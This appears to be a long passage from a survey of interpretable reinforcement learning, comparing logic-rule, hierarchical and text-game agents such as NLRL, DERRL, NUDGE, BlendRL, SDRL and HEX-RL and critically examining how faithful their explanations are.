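Inductive logic programming learns logical rules from examples and given background predicates. For example, given facts about parents and some pairs of grandparents and grandchildren, a program might learn that a grandparent is a parent's parent. An agent in the blocks world has only rewards to learn from, rather than a list of correct answers.

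Jiang and Luo deal with this by giving each fact a confidence between 0 and 1 instead of making it simply true or false. A small change in a rule's weight then produces a small change in behaviour, so training can adjust the weights by gradient, as in a neural network. Their system, NLRL, works as follows:

1. A template fixes the form of a rule: how many objects its conclusion mentions, how many extra variables its conditions may use, and whether they may include predicates that the program has invented. The program lists every rule that fits.
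2. Each candidate gets a weight, and the weights of all candidates for the same rule add up to 1.
3. The program applies all the candidates to the known facts, each in proportion to its weight. It does this several times, so that one conclusion can lead to another.
4. The resulting confidence in each action determines how likely the agent is to take it. Training then changes the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

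The last step affects how readable the rules become. If the actions' confidences add up to less than 1, NLRL spreads the remainder evenly across the actions. A good rule with a weight of 0.5 would leave about half of the agent's choices to chance, so training pushes the weight towards 1. With ordinary normalisation, a good rule would only need a higher weight than competing rules. Jiang and Luo found that this led to "tricky policies", and they call their own scheme crucial for interpretability.

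In one task, the agent had to stack four blocks into a single column. It received the predicates on, top and isFloor, and learned these rules, each with its weight in front:

```
0.964  pred1(X, Y) ← on(X, Z), top(Y)
0.970  pred2(X)    ← on(X, Y), isFloor(Y)
0.960  pred3(X)    ← on(X, Y), pred1(Y, X)
0.923  pred4(X, Y) ← pred2(X), pred1(Y, X)
0.903  move(X, Y)  ← pred3(Y), pred4(X, Y)
```

The program invented the four numbered predicates, so a reader has to work out their meanings to understand the last line. Pred2(X) is true when X is directly on the floor. Pred1(X, Y) is true when X is a block and Y is at the top of a column. Jiang and Luo find no meaningful interpretation of this combination. Pred3(X) is true when X is at the top of a column of at least two blocks. Pred4(X, Y) is true when X is on the floor with nothing on top of it and Y is any block. The last line therefore means "take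 a single block from the floor and put it on a column of at least two blocks".

This doesn't tell the agent how to start a column, although it sounds sensible. When all the blocks are on the floor, no column has two blocks, so the agent has to move at random, as Jiang and Luo acknowledge. Training on this task starts in that position. Of the 25 possible actions, 12 put one block on another, so the agent needs about two attempts on average to make its first pair. Each step lowers the return by 0.02, so the extra attempt accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.03 gap between the agent's average return of 0.91 and the best possible 0.94. A careful reader could find this flaw in the printed rules, but it is hard to see in the read-aloud version.

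Other rules are harder to read. In a task where the agent walks across a grid beside a cliff, one rule is that it steps left if a number is its own successor. This is never true, so Jiang and Luo take the rule as a sign that the agent has learned not to go left.

### Choosing conditions instead of whole rules

Listing every possible rule soon takes a lot of computation. *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning* introduces DERRL, a system that instead learns which conditions belong in a rule. In the paper's version of the blocks world, four predicates and three variables give 24 possible conditions. By the paper's formulas, NLRL would have to learn 276 weights, one for each pair of conditions, and DERRL would learn 48. DERRL also completed each episode about ten times faster in the paper's comparison.

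For each action, a small neural network gives every condition a probability of belonging in the rule. The program draws a rule from these probabilities and checks how well the current facts satisfy it. Suppose a rule has two conditions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7. If both are true, the rule scores 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. If either is false, it scores 0. The rewards are then used to train the network to produce better rules. After training, the rules stay fixed, so a reader can ignore the network that produced them.

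Users can also tell DERRL which combinations of conditions make no sense, such as two blocks each being on top of the other. If the network gives those two conditions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, training adds a penalty based on their product, 0.56. Without such constraints, DERRL learned more slowly and its rules contained redundant conditions.

For putting one block on another, DERRL learned two rules:

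- move(X, Y) ← top(X), on(X, Z), isFloor(Y)
- move(X, Y) ← top(X), top(Y), goal_on(X, Y)

Under DERRL's unstacking rule, the agent takes a clear block off another block and puts it on the floor. Z can't be the floor in this rule because DERRL requires different variables to stand for different objects. Under the goal rule, the agent puts X on Y if both are clear and the goal is to have X on Y. These rules need no invented predicates and are much easier to read than the rules from NLRL, partly because they can have three conditions instead of two.

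### Using a neural network as a guide

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, use a trained neural network to find promising rules. Their system, NUDGE, starts with a very general rule for each action, such as "jump if there is an enemy", and makes more specific versions by adding one condition at a time. It scores each version R by how closely it matches the network:

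score(R) = (1/N) Σ π_neural(s) · π_R(s),

where the sum runs over a set of recorded states, and π_R is the policy that would result if R were the only rule. The dot multiplies the two policies' probabilities for each action and adds up the results. Suppose that in one state the network jumps with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes left, while R would jump with probability 0.8 and otherwise go left. This state contributes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The number N is larger for rules whose conditions are true more often, so a vague rule doesn't win merely because it nearly always applies.

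NUDGE keeps the best rules, adds another condition to each, and repeats. It then gives the surviving candidates random weights and trains the weights on reward. At each step, a neural critic estimates whether the result was better or worse than expected, and the program raises or lowers the weights accordingly. NUDGE uses the network to suggest rules, but the finished policy chooses actions using the rules and their weights.

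In a game called GetOut, the agent has to fetch a key and go to a door while avoiding an enemy. The learned policy has five rules. In words, with their weights, they are:

- jump if an enemy is close (0.574);
- go left if you don't have the key and it is to your left (0.315);
- go right if you don't have the key and it is to your right (0.291);
- go left if you have the key and the door is to your left (0.296);
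- go right if you have the key and the door is to your right (0.562).

The printed rules also have labels such as "left_go_get_key", which Delfosse and colleagues added for clarity. Labeling a rule is less risky than naming an option after watching it, because a reader can check the label against the rule's conditions, which refer to the key.

### "Interpretability is not explainability"

A user who has read all five rules may still want to know why the agent just went right. Delfosse and colleagues therefore argue that "interpretability is not explainability". In their view, a readable policy also needs a local explanation, which shows how much each input mattered to a particular decision.

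NUDGE explains an action by calculating how much the action's score would change if each fact became slightly more or less true. Suppose the rule for going right has two conditions, "the agent has no key" with a truth value of 1.0 and "the key is to the right" with a truth value of 0.8. NUDGE multiplies these values, so the rule's value is 0.8 before weighting. Raising the truth value of the key's direction by 0.1 would raise the rule's value by 0.1. Changing the truth value of having no key by 0.1 would change the rule's value by 0.08, and changing the enemy's position would not affect it. These three facts therefore get scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, respectively. For a state like this one, Delfosse and colleagues turn the highest-scoring facts into a sentence saying that the agent goes right because it doesn't have the key and the key is on its right.

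These scores measure sensitivity, which isn't quite the same as importance. In this example, the key's direction scores higher than the missing key because the program assigns it lower confidence, although the rule needs both. A user who takes the scores as a ranking of reasons could wrongly conclude that the direction matters more.

Delfosse and colleagues also applied the gradient method to a neural agent in the same state. The key's horizontal position (1.22) and horizontal velocity (1.21) scored highest, followed by the enemy's vertical velocity (1.10) and the door's horizontal position (0.77). The agent's own position was not among them. The researchers conclude that NUDGE gives better explanations, and its explanation certainly makes more sense to a person. However, if the network did respond to the key's velocity, the neural agent's odd explanation was faithful and the fault was in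 the policy. One state isn't enough to tell whether it did.

### What the rules gain in performance

In these experiments, the readable rules usually came close to neural networks on the training task and did far better when the task changed. The table gives average returns, which are comparable only within a row.

| System and task | Situation | Rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| NLRL: build one column | Four blocks, as in training | 0.91 | 0.94 |
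| NLRL: build one column | Seven blocks | 0.83 | −0.98 |
| DERRL: put one block on another | As in training | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| DERRL: put one block on another | New goal | 0.96 | −0.18 |
| DERRL: coloured keys and doors | As in training | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| DERRL: coloured keys and doors | More keys and doors | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| NUDGE: key, door and enemies | Larger world with five enemies | 3.60 | −20.88 |

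Some of this advantage comes from the representation, not from anything the agents learned. In one test, Jiang and Luo swapped two of the four blocks on the floor. The network's return fell from 0.94 to −0.98, while the rule-based agent's return stayed at 0.91. The swap changed the network's input, which records each block's position along the floor. The designer's predicates omit that position, so the rule-based agent received the same facts in both arrangements: every block was on the floor with nothing on top.

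Logical rules don't always outperform neural networks. In a version of the cliff task where wind sometimes pushes the agent downwards, the network did better than NLRL from all three new starting points, although the network failed on larger grids. In a harder version of one NUDGE game, the rules scored 9.2 and the network 8.4, but scores varied so much between runs that the difference means little.

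People can also correct a rule-based agent by hand. In one NUDGE game, the agent has to eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones. When the game was changed so that colour determined which fish were safe, Delfosse and colleagues replaced the predicate for size with the one for colour. The agent scored 3.26 without further training, while the neural agent scored −0.37. The neural agent might have learned the new game if they had retrained it, but they couldn't makean equivalent edit by hand.

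Reading a rule can also expose a mistake. *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning* lists the rules that NLRL learned for putting one block on another. One moves X onto Y without checking that Y is clear, so the agent fails when Y is underneath X. In that paper's tests, NLRL scored only 0.51 when the number of blocks changed. In Jiang and Luo's own tests of a similar task, it scored 0.84 with seven blocks, close to the best possible 0.86. The same method can evidently learn rules of quite different quality.

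### Adding reflexes and advice

Rules work less well when success depends on quick, precise movements. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, rescues divers and comes up for oxygen. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) report that NUDGE scored −3.6 in this game, on a scale where a human player scores 100. A standard neural agent scored 61.3. Their system, BlendRL, which runs a logical policy and a neural policy side by side, scored 94.7.

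BlendRL combines the action probabilities of the two policies:

π = β · π_neural + (1 − β) · π_logic.

The weight β ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the state. In *Kangaroo*, where the player climbs ladders to reach a captured joey, the logical policy handles the route. Its rules include "go right if you are to the left of a ladder on the same floor". Another set of rules controls β, giving more weight to the neural policy when a monkey or falling coconut is close, and to the logical policy when nothing is around. BlendRL scored 474.4 in this game, compared with 112.1 for NUDGE and 98.4 for the better of two neural agents.

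A user can therefore read why the neural policy took over, but not why the agent then jumped or punched. This leaves the agent's moves unexplained when it is in danger, which is when a user might most want an explanation. Mixing the probabilities can also produce choices that neither policy favours. Suppose β is 0.5, the neural policy prefers left (0.6) to up (0.4), and the logical policy prefers right (0.6) to up (0.4). The combined probabilities are 0.3 for left, 0.3 for right and 0.4 for up, so the most likely action is up, the second choice of both policies. Shindo and colleagues note that the agent can instead switch between the policies, using only one at a time. That would make the log easier to interpret, but the neural policy's moves would remain unexplained.

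*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) returns to logical trees of action values and adds advice from an expert. After each round of training, the system, RAEL, finds the state in which its policy is most uncertain and queries the expert about it. The expert gives the preferred action and can also mark which facts matter. In one *Seaquest* example, two divers are nearby and oxygen is low. The expert advises going up and marks low oxygen as the only relevant fact, so the advice applies whenever oxygen is low, wherever the divers are. In effect, the expert explains a decision to the agent using the same predicates as the agent's policy.

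This second part of the advice made a large difference in *Seaquest*. After 300,000 training steps, RAEL scored 110 with it and 40 with the preferred action alone, while NUDGE scored 20.2 and BlendRL 0. In *Kangaroo*, the two versions of RAEL scored 55 and 51, and the other systems scored 0. Golivand and colleagues removed threats such as coconuts and missiles, and stopped training long before the millions of steps that neural policies typically need. The results therefore show how fast the systems learn easier games, and don't contradict BlendRL's high scores on the standard ones.

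Advice that is easy to understand can still lead an agent to learn bad behavior. Golivand and colleagues gave an agent the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" before training it in a simple version of *Kangaroo*. The program applied the rule by raising the estimated value of going up on ladders. The agent then learned to climb down so that it could climb up again, and got stuck in a loop.

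### Who chooses the predicates?

In most of these systems, much of the explanation comes from the predicates the designer chose. Without the predicate "fits", no rule can specify which key the robot should take in a room with two keys and two doors. The program would still produce a readable rule, such as "open the door if you hold a key", but it would be wrong about half the time. Delfosse and colleagues accept this limit, noting that NUDGE needs a sufficiently expressive set of predicates to approximate a neural policy.

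Predicates can also be too coarse. In *Kangaroo*, "the player is to the left of the ladder" is true of a huge number of different images, since the player may be near or far, facing either way, crouching or jumping. One rule can therefore cover many situations, but Golivand and colleagues point out that this coarseness can severely hinder learning when the right action depends on a difference the predicates leave out.

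One reply is that the designer needs to supply very little. Jiang and Luo gave their agent only a few basic predicates and let it invent the rest. But the program can't give its inventions meaningful names, and some, such as pred1, have no natural name at all. Users then face the same problem as with a hierarchy's latent subgoals. Delfosse and colleagues criticise invented predicates on these grounds and designed NUDGE to do without them. They still list predicate invention as a direction for future research, because they would like the program to discover useful predicates automatically.

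In BlendRL, Shindo and colleagues describe the game's objects to GPT-4o, a large language model, which writes the predicates, the rules and the code that decides how true each predicate is. The predicates then have familiar names without an expert having to write them, but each name has to match its code. In *Seaquest*, one rule sends the submarine up if the oxygen "is empty", and a function turns the oxygen level, from 0 to 100, into a truth value. If the function had its midpoint at 30, the submarine might go up with almost a third of its oxygen left, while someone who read only the rule would expect it to wait much longer.

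The program also needs a way to establish the facts that the rules use. Jiang and Luo wrote this part by hand for their simple worlds. For images, NUDGE and BlendRL can use an object detector, which is often itself a neural network. If the detector mistakes a coconut for a monkey, the agent may report that it punched because a monkey was close. That explanation would be faithful to the policy, which did respond to "monkey", but false about the game. In the Atari experiments with NUDGE and RAEL, a software library supplied the objects, so the results provide little evidence of how accurate the explanations would be with a poor detector.

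### Rules that act together

A list of rules isn't a complete policy if several can apply at once. Suppose DERRL's goal is to put block a on block b, where a is on top of c and both a and b are clear. The unstacking rule would put a on the floor, and the goal rule would put it on b. The printed rules don't determine which the program does, so a reader would also need to know how strongly each rule applies and how the program converts this into a choice. In a small worked example in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, one action's rule is satisfied and has a score of 0.5, while another's doesn't apply and has a score of 0. The program takes the first action only 62% of the time and the second action the other 38%.

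Delfosse and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the weights matter. They kept NUDGE's learned rules but set every weight to 1. In a game where the agent collects keys and opens chests, its score fell from 5.66 to 0.51, slightly below the 0.57 of an agent that acted at random. The text of the rules was the same, so somebody who read it without the weights would not know the policy. The learned weights seem to have set priorities. Rules for going to a lock with the key in hand had weights between 0.73 and 0.995, while rules for fetching keys had weights between 0.27 and 0.51.

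The problem is greater when the rules add up to a value. In *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give each action a set of rules and add the weights of those that apply, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Their rules compare numbers with thresholds and contain no relations between objects, but the difficulty would be the same for relational rules. In blackjack, one rule adds 0.349 to the value of taking no more cards if the player has at least 20. Another subtracts 0.538 if the player has at most 20 and the dealer shows a 9 or higher. Both apply when the player has 20 and the dealer shows a 9. Neither rule alone explains the agent's choice, which depends on the totals for both actions. RAEL's values are similar sums of the outputs of many trees.

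NLRL chooses actions in a way that pushes useful weights close to 1, so fewer half-active rules remain. NUDGE can delete rules with low weights after training. Both methods make the policy easier to read, but they don't show how the remaining rules compete.

Larger tasks may also need more rules. NUDGE needed only five to eight for its three main games. Yang and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 rules per action in a task where a weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill. Ten rules per action gave the highest reward, but 50 per action, or 150 across the three actions, gave the highest success rate. In a taxi task, their agent with ten rules per action scored −21.49, while a simple table of values scored 10.60. They attribute the lower score to the fixed number of rules and accept a trade-off between interpretability and precision.

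None of the experiments above tested with readers whether people can follow 5 rules, let alone 150. Jiang and Luo, Delfosse and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and the DERRL paper print their rules and interpret them themselves. Shindo and colleagues likewise call their rules transparent and support this with printed examples. Golivand and colleagues report a score for "policy fidelity", which rose from 21% without advice to 75% with full advice in *Seaquest*. But it measures how far the agent's policy agrees with rules written by GPT-5, another large language model, so a policy could score 100% even if nobody understood it.

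## What does combining hierarchy with relations add?

Combining hierarchy with relations means an explanation can include both the subgoal and the facts that led the manager to choose it. An option's name alone gives the purpose of a move, but not why the manager chose that purpose. A logical rule gives the facts behind a choice, but if it chooses single moves, the user gets a new reason at every step. Some researchers therefore use logical rules to choose the subtask and neural networks to carry it out.

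Suppose the parcel robot's room has several doors and keys, and blocks(D, P) means that door D stands between parcel P and its destination. One of the manager's rules could be

fetch(K) ← undelivered(P), blocks(D, P), shut(D), fits(K, D), not_holding(K).

When the robot steps west, a program can fill in a sentence from this rule: "I am fetching key1 because door1 is shut and in parcel1's way, and key1 fits door1." The same sentence holds for all ten moves to the key. It also answers some follow-up questions:

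| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the robot step west? | It is fetching key1 | The option in force |
| Why is it fetching key1? | Door1 is shut and in the way, and key1 fits it | The facts that satisfied the rule |
| What if door1 had been open? | This rule would not have sent the robot for key1 | A condition of the rule |
| Why did it go west before going north? | None | The worker's neural network |

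The robot's original four-line manager already referred to facts, but only for one key and one door. With variables, the same rule works for any number of keys and doors. The worker may not generalize as easily. A network that has only ever fetched key1 from its usual cell may fail to fetch key2 from another, even though the rule correctly sends the robot there.

### Plans that an expert's rules make possible

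Symbolic planning is an older way of choosing subtasks by logic. A person writes down what each subtask requires and what it changes, and a program called a planner searches for a sequence in which each subtask's requirements are met. *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) connected such a planner to options.

They tested it on the first room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb down ladders, fetch a key for 100 points and open a door for another 300, which takes more than 200 primitive actions. The expert's description names six locations and records whether the player has the key. The program derives 13 possible subtasks from this description, such as going from the lower left ladder to the key. Each subtask becomes an option that starts when one set of facts is true and stops when another set is true.

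The program trains neural networks on the subtasks in the planner's current plan. It then assigns a penalty of 10 to a subtask that succeeds in at least 90% of the last 100 episodes, and 100 otherwise. From these results it learns a value for each subtask, and the planner looks for a plan with a higher total value. Untried subtasks start with a very high value, which makes the planner more likely to try them.

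The final plan had seven subtasks and earned all 400 points after about 1.5 million steps. A hierarchical agent without the planner did not reliably reach 400 after 2.5 million steps. The plan is also a useful explanation, because each subtask sets up the next. A user who asks why the player is heading for the lower left ladder can see that the subtask for getting the key starts there.

But the plan leaves out why the planner rejected the alternatives. One of the 13 subtasks went straight from the lower right ladder to the key. The planner dropped it because the networks' success rate on it stayed low. Someone who saw only the final plan might wrongly think that the direct route was impossible.

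The planner's overall aim is also a number. In a simpler task, a taxi could deliver a passenger and collect a coupon worth 10 points. Lyu and colleagues lowered the reward for the delivery from one task to the next, and from the eighth task the taxi learned to collect the coupon and ignore the passenger. This was the best policy for those rewards, but a user would have to know the rewards as well as the plan to understand it. Lyu and colleagues call interpretability "a qualitative metric" and support their claim with the list of subtasks and graphs of the learning process, but they report no study with users.

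### Learning what each subtask needs

Writing the planner's rules by hand takes expertise, and an expert may not know how the environment works. In *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming*, Xu and Fekri (2021) have the agent learn these rules from its own attempts. Their robot moves through 16 small rooms to find a target room. Some corridors are locked, and each lock opens only with a key of the same colour.

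The program starts with a very general rule:

ReachRoom(Y) ← CurAct(X, Y).

CurAct(X, Y) means that the robot is in room X and intends to go to room Y, so under this rule the robot always gets where it wants to go. When an attempt fails, the rule has made a false prediction, and the program makes it more specific by adding a condition or replacing a variable. When an attempt succeeds that no current rule predicts, the program adds a new rule. It then adjusts the rules' weights by gradient, much as NLRL does. The robot ended up with two rules for reaching a room:

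- ReachRoom(Y) ← CurAct(X, Y), Connect(X, Y)
- ReachRoom(Y) ← CurAct(X, Y), Lock(X, Y, C), hasKeyColor(C)

One learned rule is that the robot can go through an open corridor, or through a lock if it has the key of the same colour. Another is that the robot gets a key by reaching the room that contains it.

In every other episode, the robot used these rules to practise in a simulated version of the rooms. It needed about 40% less experience than an ordinary hierarchical agent and about 30% less than SDRL. However, Xu and Fekri had stripped SDRL's expert description of all information about how subtasks change the world, so this comparison doesn't show that learned rules are better than an expert's. On a larger map with a misleading lock, the robot reused its rules and solved the task within 100 episodes, while the ordinary hierarchical agent failed to solve it in 200.

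The rules are easy to read, but they describe what will happen if the robot tries an action, not which action it will choose. A separate set of learned values, Q, determines the choice, so two robots with the same rules could behave differently. The rules can explain why the robot could pass the red lock, but not why it went to room 7 instead of room 3. A user may guess, often correctly, that it went to room 7 for the key, but the rules don't provide that reason. In the tests on new maps, the rules remained true, but the robot had to learn new values because the rooms were connected differently.

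Xu and Fekri write that interpretability is "automatically given" by the rules, and measure only learning speed and generalisation.

### Rules for choosing the subtask

Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to explaining the choice itself. They also used the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, with the same six locations, and report these rules for the upper level:

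- Move(man, key) ← WithoutObject(man, key)
- Move(man, door) ← WithObject(man, key), KeyToDoor(key, door)

So the man goes for the key if he doesn't have it, and for the door if he has the key and the key is needed for the door. The parcel robot's user would want this form of explanation. The agent took about 1.8 million steps to learn the full task, slightly more than SDRL, but didn't need an expert to describe what each subtask changes.

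The agent chooses using a network rather than by looking up these rules. The network represents each predicate as a table of which objects are related, and multiplies tables to follow a chain of relations from one object to another. At each step of the chain, it gives every predicate an attention weight, which controls how much that predicate contributes. It also gives each chain length a weight. Ma and colleagues recover a rule by multiplying these weights. If a chain's two predicates have weights of 0.8 and 0.7, and chains of that length have a weight of 0.9, the rule gets a confidence of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50.

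Further neural layers then turn the network's result into a value for each action, so a strong chain could lower an action's value instead of raising it, and its weight would not show this. Ma and colleagues picked the printed rules by hand and acknowledge that the rules "are not always true and need to be selected by a human".

One of their rules for moving blocks shows the problem:

Move(X, M) ← On(X, Y), On(Y, Z), On(Z, M).

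In a column of four blocks, this rule fits both putting the top block on the bottom one and putting the block below the top one on the floor. The agent can't make either move, because the bottom block is covered in the first case and the block to be moved is covered in the second. Yet the agent did nearly as well as possible in training, so something besides the literal rule must have guided it.

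Ma and colleagues also supplied part of the explanation themselves. They added the predicate KeyToDoor to express the knowledge that the door needs a key, and they say it makes the learned rule easier to interpret. The rule shows that the network gave weight to this knowledge, but the agent did not discover it.

### What remains unreadable below the rules

In all these systems, neural networks or tables of learned values choose the individual moves. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, seven subtasks cover more than 200 actions, or about 30 each on average. The plan doesn't explain why the agent jumps at a particular moment or why a worker fails. In SDRL, the success rate for one subtask, reaching a spot beside a rotating skull, rose to 90% and then fell back to zero. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, which a user could not have learned from the logical description.

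Even the readable level can depend on what the worker is able to do. In a second experiment, Xu and Fekri's robot had to visit coloured circles in a certain order. One rule it learned was that it could reach a yellow circle only after visiting a red one. The rules also include Connect(X, Y), which in this experiment means that the robot can get from X to Y in fewer than 300 steps. This sounds like a fact about the map, but if the worker became slower, two circles might stop being "connected" although nothing had moved.

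A designer can make the worker partly understandable by limiting what it observes. *Dynamic probabilistic logic models for effective abstractions in RL* (Kokel, Manoharan and colleagues, 2021) does this in a system called RePReL. A planner divides the goal into subtasks, and the designer specifies which facts can influence which others during each subtask. RePReL then shows each subtask's worker only the facts that affect the reward and those that can influence them, directly or through other facts.

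For the parcel robot's *fetch-key*, the reward depends on reaching the key, which is influenced only by the robot's own cell and its moves. The worker's input would therefore leave out the parcel and the door, cutting the number of cases it must cover from 20,200 to 100. This also gives users a limited but reliable explanation, since they can be sure that the parcel's position did not make the robot step west. Kokel and colleagues show that leaving out these facts does not lower the best achievable reward, provided the designer's statements about what influences what are correct. If someone moves the parcel into the robot's path, those statements no longer hold, and the worker may steer the robot into the parcel.

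### A graph of facts instead of options

Researchers have tested one system with both "hierarchical" and relational parts on people, although its hierarchy contains no options. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) presents this system, HEX-RL, which plays text adventures such as *Zork*. The player reads descriptions of places and types commands such as "take egg". A typical game has 200 command templates, with up to two blanks in each, and 700 possible words, which makes about 98 million possible commands.

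After each step, a language model answers questions about the game's text, such as "What am I carrying?". The program stores the answers as facts with a subject, a relation and an object, for example ⟨player, has, key⟩. These facts form a knowledge graph, a network of objects joined by relations, which the program divides into four parts: the attributes of objects, the player's possessions, the objects in the room, and locations. The hierarchy consists of attention over these parts. The agent chooses one command at a time and has no subgoals.

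The program explains a command by using templates to turn the facts with the highest attention weights into sentences. Peng and colleagues call this an immediate explanation. For example, when the agent uses a key, the explanation is "I have key. key is interactable."

These sentences are often true but not very informative. When the agent takes a jewelled egg, the explanation is "egg is interactable", which gives no reason to want it. When it goes west in a library, the explanation is only "I am in the Rare Books now." Errors in the graph can also make an explanation false. In one example that Peng and colleagues count as a success, the agent opens a bottle and the explanation includes "I have bottle", although in the game's description the bottle is on the table.

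### Do attention weights show the reason for an action?

Peng and colleagues treat the facts with the highest attention as the ones that most influenced the action. Their own equations give reasons for doubt. The agent chooses its command from a list of numbers v, where

v = q + Σ αᵢ gᵢ.

Here gᵢ represents one of the four parts of the graph and αᵢ contains its attention weights. The other term, q, combines the game's text with the whole graph. The explanation uses only the weights α, but the same facts also reach the decision through q. The program also lets the agent name only objects already in the graph. A fact can therefore make a command possible without receiving much attention.

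A high weight also doesn't guarantee a large effect, because later layers of the network process v further. Suppose two facts have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the later layers are 20 times as sensitive to the second. Their effects are then in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the explanation would highlight the less important fact.

One way to check whether an explanation is faithful would be to alter the highlighted fact and see whether the agent's choice changes more than it does after altering another fact. Peng and colleagues report no such test. Their explanations may well be faithful in many cases, but the weights alone aren't enough to establish this. The same is true of the rules that Ma and colleagues recovered from attention weights.

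*Learning Symbolic Rules over Abstract Meaning Representations for Textual Reinforcement Learning* (Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2023) converts the text of text-based games into logical facts and learns rules that serve as the policy. It reports that the resulting agent outperformed neural agents on unseen games. Because the agent uses these rules to choose its actions, nobody has to infer their role from attention.

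### From single commands to a whole game

An immediate explanation can't show why an action will matter later. In *Zork*, the player has to pick up a lamp early on, earns nothing for it, and needs it much later in a dark place. HEX-RL therefore also produces what Peng and colleagues call temporally extended explanations, which link an action to a later one. After training, the program saves 300 playthroughs and applies three filters to find the steps that matter:

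1. The Bayesian filter counts which steps occur together. For an earlier step A and a later step B, it calculates P(A | B), the share of playthroughs with B that also contain A. Every playthrough in which the agent opened the egg also had it taking the egg, so this probability is 1, and opening the egg becomes a possible reason for taking it. The filter keeps pairs above 0.5.
2. The language-model filter uses a model trained on transcripts of human players. It keeps B only if the model lists B's command among its 20 suggestions after seeing A and the situation at B.
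3. The semantic filter keeps pairs that involve the same object or place, and steps with a reward or an unusually high or low expected reward.

In one case, the agent left a house, walked through a forest, climbed a tree and took the egg. The filters reduced its five commands to two, "up" and "take egg". The agent can then explain that it climbed the tree to take the egg.

The Bayesian filter can keep steps that the agent often takes but doesn't need. Suppose the parcel robot opens the door in 240 of 300 saved deliveries. It picks up the key first in all 240, which gives a probability of 1. If it also crosses the middle of the room first in 160 of them, the probability is 0.67, and the filter keeps that step too. The filter can also leave out steps the agent did need when several routes lead to the same place, because no single step is common to most of them. In another *Zork* example, the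 agent used eight commands to reach and open a window, and the explanation contained only the last, "open window".

Peng and colleagues added the language-model filter partly because steps that a human player would take might lead to more natural explanations. But the agent's reasons may differ from a human player's, so the filter could make an explanation more convincing without making it more faithful. Despite the paper's title, these longer explanations are post-hoc, since the program constructs them from recordings after training.

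### What people preferred

Peng and colleagues first compared the immediate explanations with ones based on attention to words, which were phrases copied from the game's description. For opening the bottle, the phrase was about a brown sack that smelled of hot peppers. Forty crowd workers, most of them unfamiliar with the games, each judged 10 pairs of explanations from a pool of 60. At least five people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

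Participants chose which explanation made them more confident that the agent had made the right choice, which seemed more human-like, and which helped them understand the choice. They significantly preferred the graph-based explanations on all three questions. Some preferred the word-based ones. These participants found the word-based explanations intuitive but often incoherent, and described the graph-based ones as more robotic.

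The answers to the three questions were closely correlated (0.67 to 0.89), so people may have been expressing one overall preference three times. The two kinds of explanation also differed in wording as well as content, since one used complete template sentences and the other used copied fragments. Greater confidence isn't necessarily a good result, because many of HEX-RL's choices were probably wrong. It earned an average of only 28.2% of the available points across nine games, close to the best rival's 30.8%.

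In the next study, participants read a whole sequence of play and the agent's goal, then rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The longer explanations scored significantly higher than the immediate ones on only one statement, about understanding why the agent took that sequence of actions given its goal. The two kinds did not differ significantly in confidence, human-likeness, readability or ease of understanding. This result is plausible, since the filters are meant to connect actions to later goals.

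Peng and colleagues also recruited 30 people for an ablation study, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. Adding the language-model filter to the Bayesian one led to a significant preference on confidence and understanding, but not on human-likeness, the quality one would most expect a model of human players to improve. Adding the semantic filter led to a significant preference on all three. They conclude that all three filters are necessary for coherent explanations, but the study supports the narrower claim that people liked the explanations more with each added filter.

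These results are all preferences or ratings. None shows whether participants could predict the agent's next command, and people who feel they understand an agent may still predict it incorrectly. For one statement, participants rated their confidence that they could match the agent's score by following the explanation. Having them play the game could have tested this directly.

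## Can a flat neural policy be explained in the same terms afterwards?

Building subgoals or rules into a policy restricts what an agent can learn. For example, the parcel robot's manager can send the robot back for a parcel that a flat policy could have picked up on the way to the door. If a program could work out from the flat policy's behaviour that the robot gets the key, then the parcel, and then opens the door, the user would have much the same explanation and the robot would keep its faster route. There would then be far less reason to build the structure in.

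Researchers have extracted rules, subgoals and simplified graphs from trained networks. These explanations are post hoc, so they may not be faithful to the network.

### Rules from recorded behaviour

One method is to record what the network does in many states and then train a readable model, such as a list of rules, to make the same choices. However, the network often rates two actions about equally. For example, an agent crossing an empty room towards the top right corner can go up first or right first. A readable model trained to reproduce every such choice needs many rules to describe arbitrary choices.

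Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, avoid this by giving each recorded state a set of acceptable actions. An action is acceptable if its probability is at least 90% of the most likely action's. For example, if the network jumps with probability 0.40 and goes right with probability 0.37, the threshold is 0.36 and both actions count. The program can then use whichever action makes the rules simpler. It builds the list one rule at a time and scores each candidate by

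score = (Ê/E) × (P̂/Ê − P/E).

E is the number of recorded states, and Ê is the number of those that the rule covers. P is the number of recorded states in which the rule's action is acceptable, and P̂ is the number of covered states in which it is acceptable. The first factor favours rules that apply often, and the second favours rules that pick out states where their action works better than it does in general.

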